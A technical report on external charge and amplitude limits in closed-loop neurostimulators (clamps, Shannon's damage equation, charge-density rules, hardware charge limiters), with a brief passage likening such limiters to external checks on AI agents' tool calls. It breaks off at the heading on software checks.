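# Hard charge and amplitude limits outside the controller in closed-loop neurostimulators, and whether the design transfers to learned AI agents

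## What is a closed-loop stimulator, and what does it mean to limit it from outside?

A neurostimulator is a device that treats disease by delivering small electrical pulses to the brain, the spinal cord or a nerve. Usually a clinician chooses the settings, and the device repeats the same pulse until someone changes them. A closed-loop neurostimulator also records nervous system activity, and an algorithm in the implant uses the recording to adjust the stimulation while the patient goes about the day. The algorithm works within limits set from outside it. Circuit designers and firmware engineers fix some of these limits, and the treating clinician chooses the rest.

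Most of the examples below come from three treatments. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease delivers pulses to a region deep in the brain that helps control movement. Its closed-loop form strengthens the pulses when a brain rhythm associated with slowness and stiffness grows, and weakens them when it fades. Responsive stimulation for epilepsy delivers a short burst when the implant detects activity typical of the start of that patient's seizures. Spinal cord stimulation for chronic pain delivers pulses through electrodes lying over the cord, and its closed-loop form adjusts them to keep the measured response of the nerve fibres near a target. *Principles of Physiologic Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial device for each treatment, all approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

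### The implant and its pulse

The FDA approved a closed-loop mode for Medtronic's deep brain stimulation system in February 2025. The system's parts, listed in the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025), are typical. A lead is a thin insulated wire with several metal contacts, called electrodes, at the end that the surgeon places in the target tissue. An extension connects the lead to the neurostimulator, or pulse generator, a sealed case containing the battery and electronics. The clinician uses a programmer outside the body to set the amplitude, rate, pulse width and choice of contacts. The patient's programmer works only within what the clinician has configured. Boston Scientific's Vercise system has the same layout, with eight contacts on each lead and the generator near the collarbone, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for that device.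 NeuroPace's epilepsy stimulator sits in the skull instead.

Medtronic shipped its Percept implants with the closed-loop algorithm built in but disabled. After approval, a clinician could enable it in people who had carried the device for years, without changing the hardware. The hardware that generates the pulses was therefore complete and in use before any algorithm controlled it.

Three numbers describe the pulses. Amplitude is the pulse's height, which most of this report gives in milliamperes (mA). Pulse width is the duration of its first phase, in microseconds (µs), and rate is the number of pulses per second, in hertz (Hz). *Electrical Stimulation of Cells*, a 2025 review, lists typical deep brain stimulation settings of a few milliamperes, 60 to 200 µs and 60 to 130 Hz. Multiplying amplitude by pulse width gives the charge per phase, the quantity that matters most for tissue damage.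 A pulse of 3 mA lasting 60 µs carries 0.18 microcoulombs (µC).

That charge has to come back out, so each pulse is biphasic: after the first phase, current flows in the opposite direction until it has recovered the charge. Otherwise, charge would build up where the electrode meets the tissue, producing toxic chemicals and corroding the electrode, according to *A Fully Integrated, Power-Efficient, 0.07–2.08 mA, High-Voltage Neural Stimulator*. Mampre, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Active recharge biphasic stimulation for the intraoperative monopolar review*, distinguish two ways of recovering the charge. In active recharge, the device uses energy to drive a matching pulse of opposite sign, while in passive recharge it lets the charge drain away. *Does a coupling capacitor enhance the charge balance during neural stimulation?* describes a circuit in which a switch shorts the electrodes together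 through a capacitor after each stimulation cycle and opens again before the next one, so the pulse rate determines how long the charge can drain.

Passive recharge saves battery power, and it is often the only mode on non-rechargeable stimulators such as the Percept PC, as Ansó and colleagues (2022) note in *Concurrent stimulation and sensing in bi-directional brain interfaces*. The recovery current then decays exponentially. *Adaptive delivery of continuous and delayed feedback deep brain stimulation*, a computational study, models a simpler shape, with a second phase ten times as long as the first. With that shape, the 3 mA pulse of 60 µs would need a recovery phase of 0.3 mA for 600 µs. At 130 Hz a new pulse starts every 7.69 milliseconds, so both phases finish well before the next pulse.

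### Open and closed loops

A device with fixed settings runs in open loop, meaning that its pulses don't respond to what happens in the patient's nervous system. Feedback comes through clinic visits, where the patient reports symptoms and the clinician changes the settings. Marks, Piper and colleagues, in *Challenges and Opportunities for Physiologically Controlled Therapy in Neural Systems*, call each visit a balancing act between controlling symptoms and causing side effects. But a setting that suits the patient in the clinic may be too strong an hour after a dose of medication and too weak before the next one.

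A closed-loop stimulator adjusts its own stimulation. The FDA's guidance on closed-loop medical devices, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), divides them into a sensor that measures something in the patient, a control algorithm, and an actuator that delivers the energy or drug. In a neurostimulator, the actuator is the pulse-generating circuit. The algorithm sends the actuator a signal, which the actuator converts into physical delivery. The FDA lists a mismatch between the signal and the delivery as a hazard. In this report, "controller" means the algorithm and "request" means its output.

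The term "open loop" can mislead, because an open-loop stimulator may still contain a feedback circuit that adjusts the voltage to keep the current constant as the tissue's electrical resistance changes. Marks and colleagues call this a "minor loop" and prefer to classify devices by the role of the human. In a manual loop, the clinician makes every change except small adjustments left to the patient. In an automated loop, the clinician sets the target, the limits and the basic control rules, then monitors the result. They say automation reduces how often the clinician has to intervene but does not change the clinician's responsibility.

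### One cycle

In Medtronic's system, the electrodes pick up the combined electrical activity of nearby neurons, a signal of only microvolts. From this signal, the device estimates the power of oscillations in a chosen band between 8 and 30 Hz, a range that includes most of the beta rhythm, which is associated with slowness and stiffness in Parkinson's disease. The controller compares the estimate with one or two thresholds set by the clinician, and requests more amplitude when power is high and less when it is low. The limiter checks or cuts this request before it takes effect, and the generator delivers pulses at the resulting amplitude. Stronger stimulation tends to suppress the rhythm, so the loop is closed because each adjustment affects the next reading.

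The clinician can set a full ramp up or down to take from a quarter of a second to half an hour.

An error in the recording can affect every later step of the loop. Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, programmed the commercial system for eight patients and found that movement could contaminate the recording. In one patient, walking produced a false rise in beta power, and the controller increased stimulation in response. Involuntary movements can have the same effect, and more stimulation can make those movements worse. To filter out the error, the clinicians moved the sensing to the side of the brain with the cleaner signal and made the controller slower to react to brief spikes. They also lowered the upper limit on amplitude, which would have helped whatever the source of the false reading.

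### The simplest limiter

Let r be the amplitude that the controller requests, L and U the lower and upper bounds, and u the amplitude that the device delivers. The simplest limiter is a clamp:

u = min(max(r, L), U)

The inner step raises any request below L to L, and the outer step lowers any request above U to U. Suppose the clinician has set L = 1 mA and U = 3 mA, and the controller requests r = 4.2 mA. The inner step leaves the request at 4.2 mA, and the outer step lowers it to 3 mA, which the device delivers. A request of 0.4 mA would be raised to 1 mA, and a request of 2.2 mA would pass unchanged. The safety envelope is the full set of outputs that the limiter allows, which in this example is the interval from 1 to 3 mA.

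As long as L is no greater than U, the result lies between them for every number r the controller requests. The design is appealing because this holds however the controller arrived at r, whether it followed a sound rule, misclassified a footstep as a symptom or picked the number at random.

The formula requires r to be a number. If the sensor fails and the controller produces nothing usable, the device has nothing to clamp and needs a fallback, meaning a predefined output or mode it switches to. Medtronic's patients can trigger something similar by hand. When they pause the adaptive mode, stimulation returns to a fixed level that the clinician has programmed rather than turning off.

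A lower limit on stimulation is a safety measure because too little stimulation also does harm. One of Busch and colleagues' patients kept having spells of slowness although the controller was adapting properly between 2.2 and 2.7 mA. The device's log showed tremor returning at the lower limit, especially before the next dose of medication, and the clinicians raised that limit to 2.4 mA.

Real envelopes can be much narrower than the one in the example. Medtronic's programmer lets the clinician set each bound anywhere from 0 to 25.5 mA. Among the patients of Busch and colleagues who stayed on adaptive stimulation, the final distance between the bounds averaged 0.58 mA, about 2 per cent of that range. For those who kept the same contact as before, the lower limit averaged 1.71 mA and the upper 2.28 mA, compared with the 2.04 mA they had received as a constant dose. With limits this close together,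 even a faulty controller cannot move stimulation far from a setting that had already proved tolerable. The controller can still be useless, however. At the first follow-up visit, stimulation was stuck at one of its limits in 6 of 16 brain hemispheres because the thresholds did not match the patient's actual beta power. The clamp was working, but the patient was in effect back on a constant dose, and perhaps the wrong one.

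A clamp limits only the quantity it acts on. Marks and colleagues define the dose of stimulation by its amplitude, its waveform and timing, and its location. With pulse width fixed at 60 µs, an upper bound of 3 mA caps the charge per phase at 0.18 µC. A controller that could also lengthen the pulse to 120 µs could deliver twice that charge without exceeding the amplitude limit. Medtronic's adaptive algorithm varies amplitude, so one pair of bounds covers much of what it can change, but a controller that can change more settings needs a limiter that covers all of them and their combinations.

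The bounds can also vary. The clamp is an output limit, a fixed bound on each output whatever the state of the system. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider limits on the total delivered over time and on how fast delivery may change. Both are state-dependent limits, since what they allow now depends on what the device has already done, so they require an accurate record of it.

### What "outside" means

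A programmer could get the same behaviour without a separate limiter by writing the controller so that it stops raising the amplitude at 3 mA. The two designs behave the same while the controller works correctly, but a bound written into the controller is only as reliable as the rest of its code, and a new version may lack it. Here, a limit counts as outside the controller if the controller can neither change the bounds nor reach the output without going through the limiter. Whether this requires separate circuits or only separate software is an engineering question, and real devices mix several layers of both.

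Marks and colleagues argue for this kind of separation as neurostimulators come to include artificial intelligence. In their design, a safety layer would contain the actuator limits, fallback modes and alarms, and a separate "intelligence layer" would contain the algorithms that interpret data and personalise treatment. A manufacturer could then upgrade the intelligence layer without putting the safety layer's certification at risk. They do not base this recommendation on a comparison of devices built both ways. It is also meant for future devices, since they report that no FDA-approved device yet runs AI on the implanted generator itself.

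An engineer can derive a controller from a mathematical model of the patient's physiology, or write it as a table of rules taken from clinical practice. In both cases a reviewer can read the reasoning and check it. A learned controller gets its behaviour from fitting to data or from trial and error, without anyone writing explicit rules. Reviewers can examine its training data and test its responses, but there may be no list of rules to inspect. The FDA asks manufacturers who use machine learning to describe the model, the training process and how well the data represent the intended patients. It makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, and invites manufacturers to discuss the design and test plan with the agency.

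The same arrangement can be applied to software agents. A software agent is a program built on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, and it pursues a task by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment service. Each call is a request that another program can check before it runs. Clamping is harder to transfer, because it depends on having an obvious nearest permitted value. An amplitude of 4.2 mA has one, but a command to delete a folder does not, so the limiter can only let the command through, refuse it or pass it to a person.

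The hope in all these cases is that a small, fixed component that people can check thoroughly will make up for a large one that they can't. If the clamp is sound, one can ignore what the controller has learned in one respect, because no controller, however trained, can push u above U. But the formula doesn't show whether U is low enough, or whether every sequence of outputs below U is harmless to the patient. Those questions depend on facts about tissue and patients that someone has to establish by other means.

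## How is a safe amount of charge determined?

Engineers mostly rely on a 1992 formula to decide how high the upper bound can go without damaging tissue. The formula is based on experiments in which cats received stimulation for seven hours.

### How stimulation does damage

Electrons carry current in a metal electrode, and dissolved ions carry it in tissue. A small pulse can pass between them without lasting chemical change, because the charge either gathers on both sides of the boundary, as in a capacitor, or takes part in reactions that the second phase of the pulse reverses. A larger pulse pushes the voltage across the boundary outside the water window, the range in which water is stable. Water then breaks down into gas, the acidity near the electrode changes, and the metal itself may dissolve. *A universal model of electrochemical safety limits in vivo for electrophysiological stimulation*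 (Vatsyayan and Dayeh, 2022) places the critical voltage in a layer 0.1 to 1 nanometre thick.

Whether this happens depends on the charge density, which is the charge per phase divided by the electrode's surface area. The limit varies even for platinum, the usual metal. Leung, Shivdasani and colleagues, in *In vitro and In vivo comparison of the charge injection capacity*, collect published values from 30 to 490 µC/cm². The limit is higher for longer pulses, and also for rougher surfaces, because they have more real area than their outline suggests.

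Toxic chemical reactions at the electrode were an obvious possible cause of the damage that researchers saw in stimulated brains. *Comparison of Neural Damage Induced by Electrical Stimulation* (McCreery, Agnew and colleagues, 1988) tested this by placing two kinds of electrode on the surface of cats' brains. Platinum discs can exchange electrons with the tissue. Tantalum pellets with an insulating oxide coat pass current only by charging and discharging, so they should not cause the harmful reactions. Both kinds delivered the same balanced pulses for seven hours, at 80 to 100 µC/cm².

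Tissue fared about the same under both types of electrode, with no statistically significant difference. If chemistry were the main cause of the damage, tissue under the tantalum should have fared much better. Of the 33 stimulated sites in cats killed immediately after stimulation, 25 had moderate to severe damage, while tissue under unstimulated electrodes was normal or nearly so. Neurons had shrunk and darkened, but the supporting cells beside them looked healthy. The researchers concluded that most of the damage came from current passing through the tissue, probably because it made neurons fire for hours. They acknowledged that chemistry could matter more with metals that corrode more easily, higher charge densities or unbalanced pulses.

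Current also heats tissue. Heating grows with the square of the current, so doubling the current and halving the pulse duration delivers the same charge but twice the heat. A limit on charge alone that allows the first pulse therefore also allows the second.

### Direct current

Charge limits apply to the first phase of a pulse and are based on the assumption that the second phase recovers the charge. When it doesn't recover all of it, the remainder from repeated pulses produces a net direct current. *Imbalanced Biphasic Electrical Stimulation*, a study of muscle, defines this current as the difference in charge between the two phases multiplied by the pulse rate.

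The international standard ISO 14708-3 limits direct current to 0.75 µA per square millimetre of electrode, according to *Neural implants and human safety* (Antoniadis and Constandinou, 2026). For a standard deep brain contact with an area of 6 mm², the limit is 4.5 µA. A 3 mA, 60 µs pulse delivers 0.18 µC in its first phase. If the recovery phase falls short by 1 per cent, each pulse leaves 0.0018 µC behind, which at 130 Hz amounts to a direct current of 0.23 µA, well below the limit. With the same first-phase charge but no recovery, the direct current would be 23.4 µA, about five times the limit.

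Muscle seems to tolerate some charge imbalance. *Imbalanced Biphasic Electrical Stimulation* cites earlier limits at 50 Hz of 20 µC/cm² for pulses with no recovery phase, to protect the tissue, and 40 µC/cm² for balanced pulses, to protect the electrode from corrosion.

A fault in the electronics can produce direct current without any pulse. Antoniadis and Constandinou consider a transistor that breaks down in a recording amplifier connected to the brain without a capacitor to block steady current. A leak of 6.4 nanoamperes, nearly half a million times smaller than a 3 mA pulse, would bring an electrode of 8,533 µm² to the ISO limit. On a 2,000 µm² electrode, they estimate, the same leak would push the surface to the edge of the water window in about 89 seconds. The ISO limit covers stimulation, and they know of no equivalent for recording. In a closed-loop device, a clamp on the stimulation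 amplitude would not stop this leak, because it arises in the sensing circuit.

### The cat experiments

Yuen, Agnew and colleagues (1981) stimulated the surface of cats' brains at 40 to 400 µC/cm² and found that injury increased with charge density and was least at 40. The study did not establish whether density alone could predict damage or whether the total charge in each phase also mattered. At the same density, a large electrode drives far more current through far more tissue than a small one.

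In *Charge density and charge per phase as cofactors in neural injury* (1990), McCreery, Agnew and colleagues varied the size of the electrode to separate the two factors. They laid platinum electrodes of 0.002 to 0.5 cm² over the parietal cortex of adult cats, waited ten days, then delivered balanced pulses of 400 µs per phase at 50 Hz continuously for seven hours. They also inserted iridium microelectrodes of about 6,500 µm² into the cortex. Immediately after stimulation, they killed the animals and examined the tissue under each electrode for injured neurons.

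Charge density and charge per phase both contributed to neural injury, and each increased the other's effect. A density that did no harm on a small electrode could injure neurons under a large one. The interaction held over at least the ranges of 10 to 800 µC/cm² and 0.05 to 5 µC per phase.

Killing the cats right after stimulation may have exaggerated the lasting damage. In the 1988 comparison, two cats lived for another week, and by then most of the injured neurons had recovered, although some had died. But seven hours of stimulation could have been too short to reveal harm that builds up slowly. At 50 Hz, seven hours is 1.26 million pulses. A deep brain stimulator running at 130 Hz delivers that many in 2.7 hours, and it runs for years.

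### Shannon's equation

Shannon (1992), in *A model of safe levels for electrical stimulation*, turned results like these into a rule that fits on one line. With D for charge density in µC/cm² and Q for charge per phase in µC:

k = log10(D) + log10(Q)

A higher k means a higher risk of damage. Since D is Q divided by the electrode's area A, k also equals log10(Q²/A). Doubling the charge therefore raises k by 0.6, and so does cutting the area to a quarter. An engineer who has chosen a maximum k can calculate the largest permitted charge as Q = √(A × 10^k).

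The equation doesn't supply the maximum for k, which engineers usually set between 1.5 and 2. *An extraocular electrical stimulation approach*, a study of stimulation for retinal disease, reports that no damage had appeared below k = 1.5 and that damage had appeared around k = 2. The popular limit of 1.85 is usually explained as the lowest value at which the cat studies found damage, so it has no built-in margin. The gentlest setting in the 1988 comparison, 0.8 µC at 80 µC/cm², gives k = 1.81, and some sites at that setting reached grade 4 on a scale where grade 5 meant dead tissue.

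Shannon wrote that a fuller model than his line would also account for pulse rate, pulse duration, the share of time that stimulation is on, and the total length of exposure. He also proposed that limits should depend on the distance between the electrode and the tissue it stimulates. This is consistent with the 1988 experiment, in which neurons were undamaged where more than about half a millimetre of scar tissue had grown between them and the electrode.

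### Where 30 µC/cm² comes from

Deep brain stimulation has a simpler limit of 30 µC/cm². Kuncel and Grill (2004), in *Selection of stimulus parameters for deep brain stimulation*, explain that it came from the same group of animal studies. Researchers plotted charge against charge density and marked which combinations had caused damage. The largest charge that a 0.06 cm² contact could deliver without entering the damaging region was 1.8 µC, which corresponds to 30 µC/cm² and a k of 1.73.

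Kuncel and Grill call the basis of this limit questionable. The animal experiments used much lower pulse rates than deep brain stimulation does, and the threshold for damage depends on the rate. Post-mortem studies had found little harm in patients, including eight with up to 70 months of stimulation, but those patients had received charges well below the limit, so the studies could confirm only that low doses were safe. The limit of 30 µC/cm² is also an average over the contact, and current concentrates near the edges, where the metal meets its insulation. In Kuncel and Grill's model of a contact at 3 V, about a quarter of the surface carried more than the average, so parts of a contact can exceed the limit even when the average does not.

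*Electrical Stimulation of Denervated Muscle*, a review from December 2025, still gives 30 µC/cm² as the widely accepted threshold for large electrodes.

### Working the numbers

The table applies both rules to a standard contact of 0.06 cm² and a directional contact of 0.015 cm², which faces only one side of the lead. The 25.5 mA rows use the highest amplitude bound that Medtronic's programmer accepts.

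| Amplitude and pulse width | Contact area | Charge per phase | Charge density | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mA, 60 µs | 0.06 cm² | 0.18 µC | 3 µC/cm² | −0.27 |
| 25.5 mA, 60 µs | 0.06 cm² | 1.53 µC | 25.5 µC/cm² | 1.59 |
| 25.5 mA, 90 µs | 0.06 cm² | 2.30 µC | 38 µC/cm² | 1.94 |
| 3 mA, 60 µs | 0.015 cm² | 0.18 µC | 12 µC/cm² | 0.33 |

An ordinary setting is far from either limit. At the top of the amplitude range, a 60 µs pulse keeps the density below 30 µC/cm², but k already exceeds the cautious value of 1.5. Lengthening the pulse to 90 µs at the same amplitude raises the setting above both the density limit and the 1.85 line. An amplitude limit therefore doesn't cap charge density or charge per phase when the pulse width can change. Charge density also depends on the contact. On the standard contact, the amplitude that reaches 30 µC/cm² falls from 30 mA at 60 µs to 20 mA at 90 µs, and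 to 4 mA at 450 µs, the longest pulse on some older Medtronic stimulators.

The last row has the same pulse as the first but four times the charge density. A directional contact reaches 30 µC/cm² at 7.5 mA with a 60 µs pulse. A limiter with the correct amplitude and pulse width but the wrong contact on record would allow four times the intended density.

Older stimulators fixed the voltage instead of the current, which adds another unknown. By Ohm's law, the current is the voltage V divided by the impedance Z, the opposition of electrode and tissue to the flow. With W for pulse width, the density becomes:

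D = V × W / (Z × A)

Kuncel and Grill describe how Medtronic calculated its limit using a deliberately low impedance of 500 ohms. For a 0.06 cm² contact, this means volts multiplied by microseconds must stay below 900. A setting of 3 V and 90 µs gives 270, well below the limit, but 6.1 V and 210 µs gives 1,281, which exceeds it. At 500 ohms, the second setting would deliver about 43 µC/cm². At 1,348 ohms, the average resistance in Medtronic's clinical studies, it would deliver about 16 µC/cm², which is within the charge density limit. Individual resistances in those studies ranged from 610 to 2,000 ohms, and an electrode's impedance can change after implantation.

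So a voltage limit bounds the charge only if the impedance stays at or above the lowest value its designer assumed. Even at the low assumed impedance, about half of the 25,480 combinations of voltage, pulse width and rate on those stimulators fell within 30 µC/cm². The rest required a warning or a hard stop.

### How well the threshold predicts damage

Li, Frederick and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of Shannon's equation so far in *NeurostimML*. They gathered 385 combinations of stimulation settings from 58 studies published over 47 years, and classed each as damaging or not by the tissue effects the studies reported. About half were damaging, so guessing would be right about half the time. Shannon's equation was right at best 63.9 per cent of the time, with the cut-off at k = 1.79. Adding the 30 µC/cm² limit and a separate limit for microelectrodes raised this only to 64.7 per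 cent.

With the cut-off at 1.85, Shannon's equation classed as safe 63 to 66 per cent of the settings that had damaged tissue, and classed as unsafe only 7 to 9 per cent of the harmless ones. However, the collection includes data from peripheral nerves, the inner ear and microelectrodes, whereas most of Shannon's data came from discs on the brain's surface. The result therefore reflects how well the equation works as people now use it more than how well it fitted the original data from cats.

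The Shannon equation fails most clearly for microelectrodes. Experiments with contacts under 2,000 µm² found dead neurons at charges the equation would permit, and researchers set a limit of 4 nanocoulombs (nC) per phase for such contacts. On a contact of exactly 2,000 µm², the equation with a k of 1.85 would permit about 38 nC. The 30 µC/cm² rule is too strict at that size, permitting only 0.6 nC.

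Even the 4 nC limit is disputed. *Amplitude- and frequency-dependent activation of layer II/III neurons by intracortical microstimulation* puts the charge needed to restore sensation or movement at 3 to 10 nC, so a device that stayed within the limit might deliver too little charge to work. *The effects of chronic intracortical microstimulation on neural tissue* found no more damage around electrodes driven at 100 µA than around unstimulated ones, but it had few tissue samples at that current.

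Some tissue has tolerated far more charge than Shannon's equation allows. *Overcoming failure*, a 2025 review of implanted neural interfaces, reports that long-term stimulation above the usual limits in the inner ear killed no neurons but corroded the electrodes' platinum. The review argues for setting separate limits for each part of the body. *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode* reports that a coated electrode for a nerve-stimulating blood pressure implant delivered up to 255 µC/cm² in living tissue without damage from the stimulation. Shannon's equation would put the threshold near 90 µC/cm².

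There is also limited human evidence. *Electrical Stimulation Mapping of Brain Function* describes an examination of 11 sites in three patients a day after surgeons mapped their brains with stimulation at 52 to 57 µC/cm² (a k of about 2.3 to 2.4). The tissue showed no abnormality that the stimulation could explain. This result may not apply to implants that run all day, because the patients received only short bursts.

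Manufacturers have tested a much wider range of conditions than the academic literature suggests. Public regulatory files summarize their studies in pigs, sheep, monkeys, dogs and goats, which were stimulated for hours to years at 10 to 10,000 Hz, with k from below zero to 4.47. At k = 4.47, the product of charge and charge density is about 400 times its value at k = 1.85. The spread of species, sites and durations makes a few hours of stimulation on a cat's cortex look like a narrow basis for a general rule, although a value's presence in a regulatory file doesn't prove that the tissue tolerated it.

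### Proposed replacements

A natural way to improve Shannon's equation is to add the variables it leaves out. Li and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on thirteen features, including pulse shape and total charge per day. On 77 settings held back from training, it classified 88.3 per cent correctly and missed 3 per cent of the damaging ones. The University of Texas at Dallas offers the model as a free tool on its *Neurostim ML* page, which lists accuracies of about 88 per cent for the model and 65 per cent for Shannon's equation.

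That comparison probably overstates the model's accuracy. The researchers split the settings at random, so settings from the same laboratory, with the same animals and electrodes, could fall on both sides. In a second check, on 27 settings from six other publications, the model got 85 per cent right. But 22 of the 27 were harmless, so answering "harmless" every time would have scored 81 per cent. The university describes the output on its page as guidance for experiments, unsuitable for regulatory use, and notes that the FDA has not evaluated it.

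It is hard to judge safety from a single variable such as daily charge. The damaging settings in the collection had a median of 0.7 coulombs a day, compared with 0.1 for the harmless ones. Yet a deep brain stimulator giving 3 mA pulses of 60 µs at 130 Hz delivers about 2 coulombs a day, and doses of roughly that size are routine.

Vatsyayan and Dayeh start instead from physics, with an equation that predicts the voltage at the electrode surface from the electrode's size, material and spacing and from the current and pulse width. The limit is the point where irreversible reactions take over. They tested the equation on contacts from 20 µm to 1 mm across, in saline and in the brains of rats and pigs. It accounts for electrode design far better than Shannon's equation, but it predicts only the onset of electrolysis, and the tantalum electrodes of 1988 caused injury without electrolysis. Staying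 below this limit would protect the electrode and rule out one cause of injury. A doctoral thesis from the same university, *Towards Precision in Neuromodulation*, also checks a model of this kind against stained tissue.

*Energy-dependent cortical injury thresholds in high-frequency transcortical electrical stimulation* (Hardian, Kodama and colleagues, June 2026) provides evidence for counting energy when setting a safe limit. In the study, eight groups of four rats received short trains of strong one-way pulses, like those surgeons use to monitor movement pathways during an operation. Two groups that received the same energy had lesions of nearly the same depth, 209 and 211 µm, although one had received two and a half times the charge of the other. When the charge was equal and the energy differed, the higher-energy group had deeper lesions, 209 µm against 125 µm, but with four rats in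 each group this difference could be due to chance. The currents, 20 and 50 mA, were also far above those used in deep brain stimulation.

A simpler result from the same rats is stronger evidence against Shannon's equation. Ten trains of 50 mA pulses lasting 0.2 ms left no visible change, but a hundred trains of the same pulses left lesions. Every pulse had the same k, about 3.5, so no cut-off on k could have separated the two groups. Only a limit that counted past pulses could have.

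### What a fixed number is worth

Given this evidence, 30 µC/cm² is better read as the limit regulators accept without further justification than as the point where injury begins. A manufacturer that wants to exceed it may have to justify the higher charge density with bench, animal or clinical tests. Some combinations of electrode and exposure can cause damage even below this limit, and many cause none above it.

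Deep brain stimulation is reassuring mostly because patients receive charge densities far below the limit. *Acute unilateral DBS of the basolateral amygdala* (2026) cites average clinical densities of 7.2 µC/cm² for Parkinson's disease and 8.3 µC/cm² for essential tremor, roughly a quarter of the limit. For Busch and colleagues' patients on adaptive stimulation, clinicians set upper bounds that averaged 2.28 mA. At 60 µs on a standard contact, that is 2.3 µC/cm², a thirteenth of the limit.

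A controller constrained only by the 30 µC/cm² limit could stimulate at any level up to it, including doses that the post-mortem studies did not cover. The clinician's much lower bound prevents this. Clinicians usually set that bound by watching for side effects, which appear well before any tissue damage.

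## Where in the device are the limits enforced?

The clinician's bound is usually the tightest of several limits between the controller and the tissue. Some of the others are physical properties of the output circuit and hold whatever the software does. The rest are numbers in the implant's memory or checks in the clinician's programming tablet. According to Marks and colleagues, a stimulator's range of doses is limited by its hardware, its intended use, and safety standards such as those on charge density. They add that even within that range some doses may be painful or activate tissue outside the target.

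The table lists the layers from the electrode outward. A given device may lack some of them.

| Layer | What it bounds | What enforces it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series capacitor | Steady direct current through one contact | The capacitor itself | Nobody after manufacture |
| Output stage | The largest current the circuit can produce | Supply voltage and full-scale current | The circuit designer |
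| Charge limiter or monitor | Charge per pulse, sometimes also imbalance between phases | A dedicated circuit that cuts the output | The chip designer, or anyone who can reach its disabling pin |
| Implant firmware | Amplitude, pulse width, rate, number of treatments | Code on the implant's processor | The manufacturer |
| Programmer software | Settings the clinician can enter | Code on the clinician's tablet, as a hard stop or a warning | The manufacturer |
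| Clinician's range | Amplitudes the controller can deliver | Stored values that the firmware applies | The clinician |
| Patient's range | Amplitudes the patient can select | Stored values that the remote or implant applies | The clinician |

### Capacitors and the output stage

The component closest to the tissue is often a capacitor in series with the contact. Short pulses pass through the capacitor, but a steady current charges it until its voltage cancels the supply's and the current stops. *Management of stimulation safety limits in a neurostimulation system* (Moffitt, Kothandaraman and Peterson, 2016), a Boston Scientific patent, describes a deep brain stimulator with one capacitor for each of its 16 contacts, though a patented design may never be sold.

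Suppose a fault leaves a 3 mA current source switched on, with a 10 V supply and a 1 µF capacitor in its path. The capacitor reaches 10 V after 3.3 milliseconds and stops the current, but by then 10 µC (capacitance multiplied by voltage) has passed. That equals about 56 ordinary pulses of 0.18 µC. On a standard 0.06 cm² contact, it is 167 µC/cm², more than five times the usual limit. The capacitor therefore stops a continuous leak but can let a single oversized pulse through. It also protects only its own path, and the leaking recording amplifier that Antoniadis and Constandinou considered had no capacitor between it and the brain.

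The output stage behind the capacitor also limits the current. A 10 V supply can push at most 10 mA through 1,000 ohms but 20 mA through 500 ohms, so this limit loosens as the impedance falls. The current source also has a full-scale value, the largest current its digital control can set. In one version of Moffitt and colleagues' stimulator, each output goes up to 10 mA in steps of 50 µA, and a group of outputs can deliver 20 mA together. Like any amplitude limit, the full-scale current doesn't cap charge density. A 10 mA pulse lasting 60 µs gives 10 µC/cm² on a standard contact and 40 µC/cm² on a directional one.

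The supply voltage can also cause too little stimulation, because the device can't drive the programmed current through the tissue when the impedance is too high. NeuroPace's *RNS® System Programming Manual* (2026) describes alerts for this "insufficient charge" and treats an impedance above 3,500 ohms as abnormal.

### Circuits that limit charge

A designer can add a circuit solely to limit the pulse. *Controlling stimulation parameters of implanted tissue stimulators* (2006), a patent application, describes a hardware limiter inside the implant that caps the voltage, current, charge or power of a pulse "independently of the controller". The limiter can be hardwired logic or a custom chip. The application explicitly excludes the supply voltage, because a limiter has to be a tangible component added for the purpose. For an implant that delivers a drug, the equivalent is a flowmeter wired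 to a shut-off valve.

In this design, the implant can store a setting above the hardware limit, and the limiter restricts the pulse during delivery. The stored setting may then differ from what the patient receives. A clinician who reads the setting back would not learn the true dose unless the device also measures it.

Saluda Medical, which makes a closed-loop spinal cord stimulator, has applied to patent a circuit that works alongside a feedback algorithm. Single and Karantonis (2021), in *Charge Monitor*, give two reasons for it. Software can have bugs or random errors, and a change in the patient's posture can alter how strongly the loop responds, so that stimulation starts to oscillate. The resulting overstimulation, they note, may hurt more than the pain the device is supposed to treat.

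The circuit keeps a running total of the charge at each electrode. About 131,000 times a second, it estimates the current from the stimulator's settings and adds it to the total for every active electrode. The second phase of a balanced pulse subtracts what the first phase added, and the total returns to zero when the device shorts the electrodes together. If the total reaches the limit, the circuit shuts off stimulation inside the chip, regardless of the processor's commands. Stimulation can resume only after the device has shorted the electrodes and software has cleared the recorded error.

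With an accurate clock, the circuit never trips below 12.7 µC and always trips above 15 µC. Its arithmetic is coarse to save space on the chip, and it rounds each current up to the next 100 µA so that errors make it trip early. A slow clock would make it trip late, because the circuit would add up the current too rarely. A separate check therefore halts stimulation if the clock stops or its frequency is off by more than 1.6 per cent.

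Software can't disable the charge limit, but a signal on one of the chip's pins can. Software can switch off a second check, which tests for imbalance between the two phases. Single and Karantonis say that an implant with series capacitors may not need this check for safety, since the capacitors already isolate the tissue.

The limit is set in microcoulombs and does not account for the contact's area. On a 0.06 cm² brain contact, 12.7 µC would be about 212 µC/cm². Saluda's device uses different electrodes in a different part of the body, but anyone reusing the circuit with a new lead would have to choose a new limit.

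It also matters whether a circuit measures the current or infers it from the settings. Single and Karantonis describe an analogue version that charges a small capacitor with a one-tenth copy of the output current and compares the capacitor's voltage with a reference. It would catch a faulty resistor that raised the current above its setting. They prefer a digital version, which counts the current that the settings call for, so it could miss such a fault. The "Coulomb counter" in Moffitt and colleagues' stimulator responds to the actual current, because it measures the voltage drop across a small resistance in the path to the electrodes.

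A device can also correct a problem instead of shutting down. *Designing Accessible Hardware for Electrical Neuromodulation Applications* (Kolovou Kouri, 2026) describes two benchtop research stimulators that monitor unwanted reactions at the tissue and compensate for them.

### Checks in software

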